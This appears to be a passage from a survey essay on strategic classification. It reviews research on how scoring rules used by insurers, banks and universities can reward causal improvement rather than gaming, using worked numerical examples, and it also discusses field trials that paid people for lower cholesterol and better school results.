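*Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2020) also studies an evaluator who wants to improve an outcome but sees only some of the features that affect it. One of its examples is driver safety, where the visible features might include age, training and acceleration records. In the paper's model, people can change any feature, including a hidden one, with effort proportional to the size of the change.

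In their model, each feature changes separately, so changing a visible feature never changes a hidden one. Drivers also gain nothing by changing what the insurer cannot see. The best linear rule therefore gives hidden features no weight and weights the visible ones by their true effects, scaled up as far as the limit allows. In the last example, this would give the insurer (0, 0, 1), the rule that made its customers more dangerous. So whether the insurer should reward the licence depends on what else changes when people get one, which it cannot learn from the true effects alone.

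A linear score also works poorly when costs are proportional to distance. Each further step brings a driver the same reward and the same cost as the last, so she either stays where she is or has no reason to stop. Most of the paper is about pass-or-fail rules, which avoid this problem because a driver stops once she passes.

The improvement from such rules also depends on how many people are close enough to the threshold to respond. In one example, three features have equal effects and the insurer can see the second and third. Everyone starts at zero on the first two, values of the third are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and people will move at most one unit to pass. If the insurer requires a score of 1 on the second feature alone, everyone improves. If it gives the second and third features equal weight, as the simple rule would suggest, at most about 7% of people are close enough to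 respond, and the total improvement is at most a twentieth as large.

Haghtalab and colleagues have a method for finding a threshold that achieves at least a quarter of the best possible improvement. The method assumes that the data contain some random noise and that the evaluator can find where people are most concentrated.

### Learning the rule by trying it out

Shavit and colleagues show how an insurer can find the best rule by changing its prices and seeing what happens. The insurer doesn't need to learn *M* or ω⋆, although the formula *VMM*ᵀω⋆ seems to require knowledge that no insurer has, such as how learning to ride affects people's driving. Miller and colleagues showed that finding a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out causes from passive data, but changing prices gives the insurer more than passive data.

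First, the insurer publishes a rule with every weight set to 0, so nobody has a reason to change anything, and records the average outcome. Then it tries one rule for each visible feature, with a weight of 1 on that feature and 0 on the others. Suppose the average outcome is 10 under the first rule, 12 when the insurer rewards ownership, 10 when it rewards minivans and 9 when it rewards licences. Subtracting 10 from the last three averages gives 2, 0 and −1, and dividing these by √5 gives the best rule.

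This takes one more round than there are visible features, so four in the example. The insurer does not need to know what its customers did, which hidden features changed or how many hidden features there are. The method still works if only half of the customers respond, because all three differences are halved and keep the same proportions. The rounds can run at the same time on separate groups of customers, since no rule depends on the result of another.

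However, the insurer may need a lot of customers, because most people have no accident in a given year and a few have very expensive ones. If individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 20, measuring the difference between two rules with a standard error of 0.1 takes 80,000 customers per rule. Halving the error takes four times as many, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. In the paper's theorem, the number needed grows too slowly, only doubling when the permitted error halves.

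Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that the tests also make the insurer's prices less accurate while they last. In the licence round, the insurer would be paying its customers to become more dangerous. Smaller weights would do less harm, but a test with half the weight produces half the difference and so needs four times as many customers. The insurer can at least use its current prices as the starting point for the tests, since Shavit and colleagues mention in a footnote that the method also works if every test rule adjusts the same starting rule.

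The insurer also has to wait for accidents to happen before it can compare the rules. Shavit and colleagues think their methods suit outcomes that arrive quickly, such as whether a borrower repays a short loan, better than long-term success in a profession. They also assume that new people arrive in every round. If the same customers returned, someone who bought a car for last year's discount would still own it, and her careful driving would count in favour of whichever rule the insurer was then testing.

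The method also assumes that penalising a feature has exactly the opposite effect to rewarding it. The licence round shows that a reward does harm, so under this assumption a penalty would do good. An insurer could check this by testing the final rule against one that rewards only ownership.

### Retraining on people's responses

Many organisations already update their scoring rules as new data come in. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, ask whether these updates are enough to find out which features matter. They object to testing features one at a time because a bank, for example, would not want to ignore most of what it knows about a borrower just to test one feature.

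In their example, a university notices that students whose parents drive expensive cars to the visit day tend to do well. The car is a sign of other advantages but does not itself improve results. If the university rewards it, families rent expensive cars and the link between cars and results weakens, so the next regression gives cars less weight. If the university rewards school grades instead, students work harder at school and then do better at university, so grades keep their weight.

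Each person in the model has a fixed budget and spends all of it on the feature that raises their score most per unit spent. After each group, the evaluator runs an ordinary least-squares regression on all the data so far and publishes the result as the next rule. Bechavod and colleagues prove that this recovers the true effect of any feature that enough people have changed. But it may never recover the effect of a feature that nobody has changed.

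Suppose two features have true effects of 1 and 2 on the outcome, both are equally easy to change, and everyone starts at zero on both. The first rule happens to reward only feature 1, so everyone raises it by 1 and gets an outcome of 1. The data show that feature 1 has an effect of 1, but they fit any effect of feature 2 equally well. A common way to break such ties is to choose the smallest weights, which gives the rule (1, 0). Everyone in the next group then changes feature 1 again, and nobody discovers that feature 2 has twice the effect.

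Bechavod and colleagues propose breaking ties in favour of large weights on whatever is still untested. With the rule (1, 5), everyone in the next group changes feature 2 and gets an outcome of 2, and the next regression gives the correct rule, (1, 2). Repeating this recovers all the true effects after at most as many groups as there are features. Quadrupling the total number of people then roughly halves the error. This is still an experiment, since for one round the evaluator gives feature 2 a weight of 5 when its true effect is 2. Unlike in the insurer's tests, the evaluator keeps rewarding the features it already understands, and sets a weight too high only when the data do not determine it.

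Bechavod and colleagues assume that changing one feature affects the outcome but no other feature, and that everything affecting the outcome except random noise is visible. Neither assumption holds for the insurer. If its customers were alike before they responded, a regression on their responses would give ownership an effect of 2 and the licence an effect of −1. These are the total effects of buying a car and learning to ride, including the resulting changes in careful driving. The true effects of the features themselves are 0 and 1.

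### Changes of rule as an instrument

Hidden features can bias a regression even when people cannot change them. For example, students from well-off families may have better school grades and also do better at university for other reasons, such as having more support. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by using changes in the scoring rule as an instrumental variable. An instrumental variable affects the outcome only through the features of interest and is unrelated to people's backgrounds.

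Harris (2021), in *Strategic instrumental variable regression*, illustrates the problem using the example of ice cream and sunburn. People who eat more ice cream get sunburned more often, but only because hot weather leads to both. To find out whether ice cream causes sunburn, we could check whether sunburn changes when something unrelated to the weather changes how much ice cream people eat. A university can run a similar test by varying its admissions rule at random, since the rule changes what applicants work on but not their family background.

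To make the estimate, the university first measures how changing the rule affects applicants' features, and then how it affects their later results. If raising the weight on school grades by one unit raises school grades by 0.4 points and university grades by 0.2 points, then one extra point of school grades adds an estimated 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 points to university grades. With several features, the division is done with matrices.

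Harris and colleagues test this on artificial applicants modelled on real data about 1,000 students. They set the true effect of high-school grades on university grades to 0.5 and the true effect of the SAT, an American admissions test, to zero. Advantaged applicants start with an average SAT score of about 1000, compared with about 800 for disadvantaged ones. Advantaged applicants also find it easier to improve, and their university grades are one point higher for reasons neither feature captures.

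The experiment has 5,000 rounds with one applicant each, and the results are averages over ten runs. An ordinary regression wrongly estimates that 100 more points on the SAT raise university grades by about 0.05 points, and more data do not correct this. The instrumental-variable estimate approaches the true value of zero, and its error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of applicants. Since the applicants behave exactly as the model assumes, the experiment checks the mathematics but does not test how useful the real SAT is. Harris makes a similar point in his summary.

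The university in the experiment also varies its rule widely. The weight on the SAT is negative for more than a third of applicants, who would therefore benefit from lowering their scores. Harris and colleagues suggest that a real university could instead make small changes to a reasonable rule, but this requires more applicants. Halving the spread of the weights requires four times as many applicants under the usual formula for such regressions, and sixteen times as many under the guarantee Harris and colleagues prove.

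The method fails for the insurer because the rule affects accidents through careful driving as well as through the visible features. Rewarding ownership raises ownership by 1 and the outcome by 2, so the estimated effect of owning a car is 2 instead of 0. Harris and colleagues recognise this problem and illustrate it with car insurance. They also show that more data cannot solve it. If a hidden feature always changes by the same amount as a visible one, no evaluator can tell whether each has an effect of 1 or the visible one has an effect of 2 and the hidden one has none.

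The same problem may arise with students. Someone who studies harder to improve her school grades may learn things that help her at university but that her grades do not reflect. The method would attribute the benefit of that learning to her grades.

The insurer can still use the second stage of the calculation, which measures how the outcome changes with the weights. The results are 2 for ownership and −1 for the licence, and the insurer needs these numbers to find the best rule. They are correct whatever the hidden features do, because they include all of the rule's effects, even the side effects. The mistake is to divide them by the changes in the visible features and treat the results as the effects of those features.

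The division can also lead to a worse rule. Suppose that each unit of customers' effort produces only half as much car ownership and half as much careful driving. A unit weight on ownership then raises ownership by 0.25 and the outcome by 0.5. Dividing the second number by the first still gives 2, but the weights on ownership and the licence should now be in the ratio 0.5 to −1, because rewarding ownership now does less to encourage careful driving.

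Harris and colleagues raise an objection that applies to the insurer's best rule even if its numbers are right. Suppose two people have the same causal features and are equally able to improve them, but one finds it much easier to change a feature that has no effect on the outcome. If the evaluator rewards that feature, the two can get very different scores. In the insurer's case, people who can afford a new car would pay less than equally careful drivers without one. A rule based on the true effects avoids this unfairness.

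*Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) extends the idea of experimenting with rules. Its algorithms choose each new rule based on earlier responses, to find out which features cause which and use that to improve the rule.

### When the evaluator sees only the people it accepts

All these methods need outcomes for everyone who responds to a rule. But a university sees grades only for the students it admits, and an insurer sees accidents only for the people who buy its policies. *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (Vo, Aadil and colleagues, 2023) shows that these missing outcomes can undermine the earlier results, because a new rule changes who gets in as well as what applicants do.

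Suppose a university has a fixed number of places and gives the SAT more weight. It will admit more people with high SAT scores and weak school grades. If only school grades matter for later success, the average university grade falls, and the university may conclude that a higher SAT score does harm.

Selection also changes the evaluator's goal. A university that cares only about the students it admits can do better by choosing applicants who would succeed anyway or by encouraging applicants to improve, and the best rule for one purpose may be poor for the other. Vo and colleagues find that the best rule overall is generally a compromise between the two and can leave applicants less prepared than they would otherwise be.

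With a single university, Vo and colleagues can correct for selection if all applicants respond to the rule in the same way. With several universities, each one's rule affects the applicants that the others see, and an applicant with more than one offer can accept only one, so no university can work out the true effects from its own records. Vo and colleagues propose that all the universities follow a common procedure when they set their rules, and think this would require a regulator.

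## A bank that cannot see why some borrowers repay

The car insurer benefited from rewarding car ownership, which has no effect of its own on accidents, because buying a car made people drive more carefully. A bank that rewards a trait good borrowers share may gain nothing, because some causes of repayment, such as having parents who can help in a bad month, stay the same whatever the applicant does.

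Suppose a bank checks whether applicants have gone overdrawn in the past year. Half have not, and 90% of them repay their loans. Of the other half, 50% repay. Two explanations fit these figures equally well. Perhaps some applicants have parents who send money when it runs short, which prevents overdrafts now and missed loan payments later. Or perhaps some applicants budget carefully, which also prevents both. In either case, the causal graph has arrows from the hidden cause to both the clean record and repayment, but no arrow from the record to repayment.

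To keep the example simple, suppose that before the bank rewards clean records, people have them only because of the hidden cause. Once the bank starts rewarding them, everyone else gets a clean record too, either by budgeting or by hiding their overdrafts in an account at another bank.

| | Hidden cause is family money | Hidden cause is budgeting |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment before anyone responds | 70% | 70% |
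| Repayment if the others hide their overdrafts | 70% | 70% |
| Repayment if the others start budgeting | Impossible | 90% |

An applicant can work on budgeting, as the fire-service recruit can train, but no effort can change family money or inherited lung capacity. Even when budgeting is the hidden cause of repayment, applicants may find it easier to hide their overdrafts than to budget. If a quarter of them budget and the rest hide their overdrafts, repayment rises only to 75%.

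### What happens when someone changes a feature

Miller and colleagues describe such responses as interventions in a causal model. The model has an equation that calculates each feature from its causes and some random noise. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. An applicant who hides her overdrafts replaces the equation for her record. The record does not appear in the equation for repayment, so her chance of repaying is still 50%. The 90% in the bank's data is the repayment rate of people who had clean records for other reasons.

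To measure improvement, the bank therefore has to estimate a counterfactual probability, the chance that this applicant would repay if she had a clean record, given that she started with overdrafts. Her starting point matters because it is evidence of what the bank cannot see. In the family-money version, her overdrafts show that her parents do not help her, and her parents still won't help after she hides the overdrafts.

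Miller and colleagues compare the scoring rule to a medical treatment, and the improvement to the treatment's effect on people's outcomes. Estimating the improvement raises the same difficulties as estimating a drug's effect from patients' records.

### From good incentives to the direction of causation

How much does a bank need to know about causes to design a rule that makes people more likely to repay? Miller and colleagues consider a solver that takes the joint distribution of all the features and the cost of changing each one, then either returns a rule that raises the average outcome or reports that no such rule exists. They prove that anyone with such a solver could use it to find the direction of every arrow in a causal graph.

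The proof starts from the graph's skeleton, which shows the features that have a direct causal link but not which way the arrows point. To find out whether savings affect income or income affects savings, one would:

1. Treat income as the outcome to improve.
2. Make savings free to change, and everything else too expensive to be worth changing.
3. Add a copy of each person's original savings as an extra feature, so that the rule can still take account of where people started.
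4. Ask the solver for a rule that raises average income.

If savings affect income, such a rule exists. It accepts people who move their savings to the level that is best for income, given their other features. If income affects savings instead, no change in savings can raise income, so the solver must report failure. Testing every link this way takes one question per link.

Data often do not show which feature affects the other. With two yes-or-no features, such as having savings and having a steady job, any table of frequencies is compatible with either direction. The two cases can have the same data and costs but require different answers, so no method can always solve the problem from data and costs alone. The bank also needs some other knowledge or an experiment.

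The theorem assumes that the solver gets the exact distribution, not a sample, and that for every arrow some change in the cause raises the average of the effect. The second assumption holds in a broad class of models where each feature is a function of its causes plus independent noise. It fails, for instance, if the outcome is the cause multiplied by a random number that averages zero, because changing the cause then affects only how widely outcomes vary.

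The theorem also assumes that no two features share a hidden cause, so it does not cover the bank's problem with family money. Hidden causes do not make the problem easier. If family money explained the whole link between savings and income, the solver would have to report failure in both directions, and we would still learn something about causes from that answer.

A bank can find one good rule by luck, or by trying several as the insurer did, without knowing the whole graph. The proof does not rule this out, because it requires a solver that works for any assumption about how much effort it takes to change the features, including artificial cases where people can change only one.

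Some earlier papers avoid the difficulty by assuming a cost function in which a change takes more effort the more it improves the outcome, and none if it doesn't improve it. Miller and colleagues show that working out such a function from data requires the same causal knowledge. For example, if people can change only their savings, the function is zero for every change exactly when savings do not affect income.

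### How applicants' responses make old data misleading

When applicants respond to a rule, the bank's old data may no longer describe them accurately. The mix of applicants may change, and so may the repayment rate among applicants who look the same. Horowitz and Rosenfeld show that the kind of feature the bank uses determines which of these changes happens.

If every applicant with overdrafts on their record hides them, the share of applicants with clean records rises from 50% to 100%. The repayment rate among them falls from 90% to 70%, because hiding an overdraft doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. Now suppose the bank uses income instead, starting from the same percentages, and a higher income does make people more likely to repay. If everyone on a low income raises it, the share of high earners also rises to 100%, but 90% of them still repay.

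This works only if income is independent of the hidden causes. Suppose 95% of high earners from well-off families repay, compared with 75% of other high earners. If three quarters of the original high earners come from well-off families, 90% of the original high earners repay. If only one quarter of the low earners come from such families, 80% of them will repay once they raise their incomes. When the two groups are the same size, the rate for all high earners falls to 85%, so a bank that still predicts 90% is too optimistic. This can happen even if its rule uses only true causes of repayment.

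For a bank that cares only about accuracy, one advantage of a proxy is that changing it does not affect repayment. If the bank knows how hard the proxy is to change, it can calculate from old data who will change it and how often they will repay. With a causal feature such as income, the bank has to predict how people will behave at income levels they have never had, and it may have seen few people like them at those levels.

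Horowitz and Rosenfeld's method predicts the new outcome from the new value of the causal feature and the original value of a proxy, which serves as a clue to the hidden cause. They tested it on card fraud and spam data, with simulated responses and outcomes.

| Method | Accuracy, card fraud | Accuracy, spam |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Expects responses but assumes outcomes stay fixed | 78.4% | 84.0% |
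| Expects both responses and changes in outcomes | 86.6% | 92.4% |

A version that retrained on only the causal features also improved over ten rounds, but by much less than theirs. In another test, they gave the method false information about which features were causal. Accuracy fell slowly as the number of mistakes grew, but it fell sharply when they discarded the same features. In the fraud experiment, their method raised accuracy but left people worse off on average. Average welfare, measured as the value of the decisions minus the cost of responding, was 0.25 under the method that ignores responses and −0.48 under theirs.

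In one of their artificial examples, the best rule uses only a non-causal feature. Raising the causal feature helps up to a point and then does harm, so rewarding it turns good cases into bad ones. A bank could face this problem if applicants worked so many extra shifts to raise their income that they fell ill and lost their jobs.

### A causal rule that makes no mistakes

Góis, Günlük and colleagues make a strong case for causal features in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*. Their model allows for a hidden cause that applicants cannot change and that affects both the outcome and a proxy. In their running example, income affects repayment, while education only reflects the applicant's social background.

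A numerical example from the paper's appendix can be put in these terms. Incomes are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and half of the applicants have family support. An applicant repays if her income plus 0.5 for family support is at least zero. Everyone with an income of zero or more therefore repays, and nobody below −0.5 does. Góis and colleagues call the range between −0.5 and zero the ambiguous region. People in it repay only if they have family support, which the bank cannot see.

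The bank ignores education and requires an income of at least zero. Suppose applicants will raise their incomes by up to 0.5 to get a loan. Everyone in the ambiguous region then moves up to zero, where they repay with or without family support. Those below −0.5 would need a larger increase, so they don't respond, and the bank is right to reject them. The bank makes no mistakes even though it still can't see who has family support. If applicants were willing to raise their incomes further, some of those below −0.5 would also reach zero and repay, and the same rule would still make no mistakes.

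By the general theorem, some rule based only on causal features has zero error whenever applicants are willing to make a large enough change. The outcome must depend only on the causal features and the hidden cause, with no further randomness. Increasing a causal feature must never make the outcome worse, and a limited amount of improvement must be enough to make up for the worst value of the hidden cause.

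This last condition is demanding for applicants. In the example, a quarter of them have to raise their incomes to get a loan, and half of that quarter have family support and would have repaid anyway. The bank doesn't have to tell the two groups apart because it requires both to raise their incomes, although only those without family support need a higher income to repay.

If applicants are less willing to change, education becomes useful again. When they will raise their incomes by at most 0.2, the best rule based on income alone gets 7.5% of cases wrong, and the best linear rule that also uses education gets 6.3% wrong. Góis and colleagues find that the income rule becomes optimal once applicants will raise their incomes by up to 1/3, although the theorem guarantees this only from 0.5. They describe a sudden switch at 1/3, but some rules that use education tie with the income rule until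 0.5. At 0.4, the bank could start from a required income of 0.1, lower it by 0.1 for each extra unit of education, and get 2.5% of cases wrong, the same as with the income rule.

### When some doubt always remains

Real repayment involves chance, and family support may matter at every income. No rule can then move everyone out of doubt. For this case, Góis and colleagues measure error by cross-entropy, which penalises a predicted probability more heavily the less likely it made the actual outcome. They split the error into three parts:

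- randomness that would remain even if the bank knew the hidden cause
- missing information about the hidden cause
- transfer error, which comes from applying predictions learned before people responded

Suppose that, because of family money, 99% of people with clean records and 41% of those with overdrafts used to repay. Once everyone with overdrafts hides them, every record looks clean and 70% of people repay, but the bank still predicts 99%. Its average error is 1.39, of which 0.37 comes from randomness, 0.24 from missing information and 0.78 from transfer error. If the bank had ignored the records and predicted 70% for everyone, its error would have been 0.61 both before and after people hid their overdrafts. Using the records made its error 0.24 lower than this at first, at 0.37, but 0.78 higher afterwards.

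Góis and colleagues prove that a causal rule has no transfer error, given that income is independent of family background in their model, and that its total error has an upper limit, while a rule that uses the proxy has no such limit. In the example, if the bank had predicted 99.9% instead of 99%, the transfer error would have been 1.46, and it keeps growing as the prediction approaches certainty. A bank can limit this error by never making such confident predictions, and can correct the mistake by retraining on newer data.

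In the simulations, the risk depends on how easily people can change the proxy. When the proxy is much easier to change than the causal feature, the causal rule is far more accurate. When it is much harder to change, people leave it alone, so it remains a good sign of the hidden cause and the rule that uses it is slightly more accurate. Trusting an easily changed proxy therefore reduces accuracy much more than ignoring a stable one.

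Góis and colleagues repeated the simulations with incomes and ages from a credit-risk dataset and got similar results. They used age as the proxy that applicants change to get a loan, although real applicants cannot change their age. They also generated the hidden cause and repayment rather than taking them from the dataset. The dataset makes the spread of incomes and ages more realistic but does not test how borrowers respond.

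### Can the bank and its applicants both gain?

A bank that anticipates how applicants will respond sets a stricter rule than one that does not. Under fairly general conditions, Góis and colleagues show that this makes applicants worse off on average if they care only about getting the loan. Fewer applicants get a loan, and many of those who do have to work harder for it.

But defaulting can cost a borrower her home, so she may be better off under a rule that makes her able to repay. In the income example, suppose a loan is worth 0.5 to an applicant and she loses some amount if she defaults.

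| | Rule that ignores responses | Rule that anticipates them |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who get a loan | 87% | 75% |
| Applicants who get a loan and default | 16% | 0% |
| Average benefit to applicants, not counting defaults | 0.38 | 0.31 |

The stricter rule is better for applicants on average once a default costs them about 0.43. A loan is worth 0.5, so at that cost a borrower who defaults is still slightly better off than without the loan. The stricter rule can be better even then because some of the people who would have defaulted raise their incomes further and repay.

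In the example, the share of applicants who get a loan falls more for those with family support (from about 93% to 75%) than for those without it (from about 82% to 75%). The lenient rule counts education in an applicant's favor, and people with family support tend to have more of it. Nobody in the example studies to get a loan, because raising income is an easier way to pass. About 85% of the defaults are by people without family support, for whom the bar is too low. The rest are by people who have family support and so much education that the income the bank requires of them falls below −0.5.

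Góis and colleagues also simulate banks that would rather find a good borrower than correctly reject a bad one. If such a bank ignores how applicants respond to its rule, it lowers its standard for approval and accepts more people who default. If it anticipates their responses, it can instead get some of these people to improve, which benefits both the bank and borrowers if defaulting does borrowers enough harm. When the bank's preference for lending is very strong, both approaches lead to the same rule.

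### Treating every correlation as a cause

In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) avoid sorting features into causes and proxies by assuming that people who change their features will repay as often as people who already had those features. If so, applicants who hide their overdrafts would start repaying 90% of the time. That prediction is correct if a clean record itself makes people repay, but not if it merely reflects family money.

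The assumption gives the bank a rough guide to where its threshold should be. If there is one feature, a bank that ignores responses sets the lowest threshold, and a bank that treats every response as gaming sets the highest. A bank that expects real improvement should choose one in between, because some people who raise their feature to meet the threshold become good borrowers.

On a dataset of home-equity credit lines, their method had an error of 22.0%, compared with 32.5% for a method that assumes outcomes stay fixed and 38.9% for an ordinary classifier. It led 92 people to respond, and 47 of them went from a bad outcome to a good one. But a model fitted to the original data generated these outcomes, so the experiment assumes that changing a feature has the effect its correlation with the outcome suggests. The bank would have to check this assumption before relying on the 47 improvements.

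For evaluators who cannot estimate outcomes after people respond, Shrivastava and colleagues more cautiously recommend the one of the two simpler rules that treats all responses as gaming, because it is always at least as accurate as the one that ignores them. This holds even if their main assumption is partly wrong. If only a fixed share of the expected improvement is real, each rule's error is a weighted average of its errors when all of the improvement is real and when none is. The rule that assumes gaming does at least as well in both cases, so it also does at least as well in between. But this advice concerns only accuracy, and does not help the bank choose which features to reward if it wants more people to repay.

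### Should the bank use only causes?

A bank that scores borrowers only on causes of repayment will not reward them for hiding overdrafts. It also avoids the largest errors in the simulations by Góis and colleagues. But the bank must know which features are causes, and Miller and colleagues showed that data alone may not reveal this. Scoring only on causes can also remove the only reason people have to improve.

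*Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) gives the clearest example of this, an employer who tests job applicants for skill. A high test result does not make anyone skilled, so a rule that uses only causal features would ignore it. But in the paper's model, which builds on one by the economists Coate and Loury, workers can improve their chances of a high result only by acquiring the skill.

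A worker trains if the wage times the increase in her chance of passing is more than her cost of training. Suppose the wage is 10 and workers' training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. If 80% of skilled workers and 30% of unskilled workers pass, training is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5, so half of all workers train. If the test is so easy that 98% and 90% pass, only 8% train. If it is so hard that 10% and 1% pass, 9% train. If the employer ignores the test because it does not cause skill, nobody trains.

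Somerstep and colleagues find that employers who anticipate this response do better and have a more skilled workforce than employers who only react to the current workforce. But in a more elaborate model of the labour market, such employers can leave workers worse off overall, and inequality between groups can persist. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (2024) generalises the model to people who respond through an action that need not be the outcome itself. For example, a borrower might respond by budgeting, where the outcome is whether they repay the loan.

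The skill test and the overdraft check are both non-causal, so an evaluator cannot use that label to decide whether to use them. The bank needs to know whether the hidden cause affects repayment, whether applicants can change it, and whether changing it is easier than faking the record. The bank cannot answer the last two questions from old data on overdrafts and repayments.

The bank could learn some of this from a trial in which it rewards clean records for a random half of its applicants and compares how often the two halves repay. It would have to lend to some people it would normally reject, since it never finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. If the rewarded half repays more often, applicants are changing something that affects repayment. If only their records improve, the bank still doesn't know whether budgeting has no effect, whether people cannot learn to budget,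 or whether hiding overdrafts is easier than budgeting.

The bank could then check applicants' accounts at every bank and run the trial again. If budgeting is the hidden cause and applicants are willing to learn to budget, repayment should now rise. If the hidden cause is family money, neither records nor repayment will change much. The clean record would then predict repayment accurately and reliably, but the bank would be using it to give cheaper loans to people whose parents have money.

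## Field trials that paid for lower cholesterol and better school results

Doctors and economists have run trials much like the one that would help the bank. Some people earn money for a measured result, such as lower cholesterol or a better test score, and others do not. In the models described so far, such a payment also encourages the unmeasured behaviour behind the result if the behaviour affects the result, people know that it does, and changing it is not too hard for them.

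### Paying patients and their doctors

Patients can lower their LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, by taking a daily drug called a statin or, usually to a lesser extent, by changing what they eat. In *Effect of Financial Incentives to Physicians, Patients, or Both on Lipid Levels*, Asch, Troxel and colleagues (2015) tested payments on 1,503 patients with high LDL and a raised risk of heart disease at three medical practices in the northeastern United States. They randomly assigned doctors to four groups, and each patient joined her doctor's group.

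The payments lasted a year. Each quarter, a patient's target was either to lower her LDL by another 10 mg/dL or to reach a fixed healthy level. In one group, doctors earned $256 per quarter for each patient who met the target, up to $1,024 per patient over the year. In another, patients entered a daily lottery worth $2.80 a day on average. A patient could win only if she had opened her pill bottle the day before, and she could collect her winnings only if she met her LDL target. In the third group, doctors and patients could both earn money, at half these rates. The control group earned nothing for results. All patients got a pill bottle that sent a signal whenever they opened it, and up to $355 for taking part.

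| After 12 months | Control | Money for patients | Money for doctors | Money for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in LDL (mg/dL) | 25.1 | 25.1 | 27.9 | 33.6 |
| Difference from control (mg/dL) | | about 0 | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| 95% interval for the difference | | −4.9 to 4.8 | −1.7 to 7.4 | 3.8 to 13.3 |
| Patients who met their LDL goal | 36% | 40% | 40% | 49% |
| Days on which patients opened the bottle | 27% | 34% | 31% | 39% |
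| Patients who started a statin or moved to a stronger one | 27% | 25% | 33% | 38% |

Only the group with money for both did clearly better than the control group. Its LDL fell by 8.5 mg/dL more, from a starting level of about 160, and the improvement was still there three months after the payments stopped. But the control group's LDL fell by three times that difference, though nobody in that group was paid for results. Asch and colleagues suggest that those patients took more care because they knew someone was watching, or that many had joined the trial after an unusually high reading and would have had a lower one next time anyway.

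The bottles and the prescription records show that some of the extra effort went into medication. Asch and colleagues report nothing about patients' diet or exercise, so we can't tell whether those changed too. Medication alone could explain the result. A daily statin typically lowers LDL by a third or more, which is at least 50 mg/dL for these patients. If patients took their pill whenever they opened the bottle, opening it on 12 more days in every hundred would lower LDL by about 6 mg/dL. Stronger prescriptions could account for the rest.

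The lottery also gave patients little reason to change their diet. A patient who ate better but didn't take her pills would have won nothing, however far her LDL fell. Diet could help only patients who already took their pills, by getting them to the LDL target. The doctors had more choice, since they earned the same money whether a patient's LDL fell because of a new prescription or a better diet. Even so, paying only the doctors had a small and uncertain effect.

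One possible reason neither payment worked alone is that a statin helps only if a doctor prescribes it and the patient takes it. About half of the patients were not on a statin at the start and could not prescribe one for themselves. Among these patients, LDL fell by 16.2 mg/dL with the lottery and 17.7 in the control group. The causal graph for heart disease cannot represent this dependence, because it adds up the effects of different actions. In the trial, the separate effects of paying doctors and paying patients add up to about 3 mg/dL, compared with 8.5 when doctors and patients shared the money. But a rough calculation from the published intervals gives the difference a 95% interval from about −1 to 12, so the effects could still be additive.

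Patients who were offered only the lottery opened their bottles more often, but their LDL fell no further than in the control group. Some may have opened the bottle without taking the pill. The trial is too small to show whether they did, because taking pills on seven more days in every hundred would lower average LDL by only about 4 mg/dL, which is within the confidence interval. Only about 6% of eligible patients enrolled, and they may have been more willing to change than the rest.

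The causal link for statins was well established and easy to explain to patients, so the trial mainly tests whether people can and will act on a link they know about. The trial tests none of the three conditions for diet and exercise.

Later trials are less encouraging. *Effect of Patient Financial Incentives on Statin Adherence and Lipid Control* (Barankay, Reese and colleagues, 2020) tested paying patients to take their statins. According to a review, *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management*, the trial had 805 patients and the payments lasted six months. Patients who could earn money opened their pill bottles more often during those months, but after a year the change in their LDL did not differ significantly from the control group's. The payments had ended six months earlier, so any benefit may have faded.

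Reese, Barankay and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Financial Incentives for Process, Outcomes, or Both on Cholesterol Level*, came closer to testing the models. They paid some of their 764 patients for taking statins, some for lower LDL, and some for both. Patients paid only for lower LDL were free to choose how to achieve it. LDL changed by about as much in all three paid groups as in the control group. If the payments led anyone to eat better, the effect on LDL was too small to notice.

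A trial would have to record diet and exercise in every group to find out what patients put their effort into. Asking patients would not be enough, since people paid for being healthy may exaggerate their good habits.

### Paying pupils for books, tests and grades

*Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) reports trials in 203 schools in Dallas, New York and Chicago, with about 27,000 pupils. Schools volunteered, and a random draw decided which would offer payments for a year. Pupils in Dallas earned money for reading books, which is an input to learning, while those in New York and Chicago earned it for results.

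The table shows the effects on separate tests that carried no reward for pupils, measured in standard deviations of pupils' scores. A gain of 0.1 would move an average pupil past about 4% of the others. Standard errors are in brackets, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| Pupils | What earned money | Average earnings | Effect on reading | Effect on maths |
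|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, second grade | $2 for each book, after passing a quiz on it | $13.81 | 0.012 (0.069) | 0.079 (0.086) |
| New York, fourth grade | Up to $25 for each of ten tests | $139.43 | −0.026 (0.034) | 0.062 (0.047) |
| New York, seventh grade | Up to $50 for each of ten tests | $231.55 | 0.004 (0.017) | −0.031 (0.037) |
| Chicago, ninth grade | Up to $50 for each grade in five courses, every five weeks | $695.61 | −0.006 (0.028) | −0.010 (0.023) |

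None of these effects is clearly different from zero. Fryer warns that the trials cannot rule out gains of around 0.1, but in New York and Chicago the intervals rule out gains that large on every test except fourth-grade maths. His more important warning is that the payments cost so little per pupil that even a gain of 0.016 in Chicago, too small for the trial to detect, would have made them worthwhile.

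In New York, the payments did not even raise scores on the paid tests. On the last paid maths test, seventh graders in schools with payments scored 0.115 standard deviations lower than the control group (standard error 0.047). In Chicago, paid grades rose by 0.093 (standard error 0.057), and pupils passed about half a course more. Their scores on the separate test did not improve, but Fryer notes that this test is only loosely connected to classwork and that pupils took it about four months after the payments ended.

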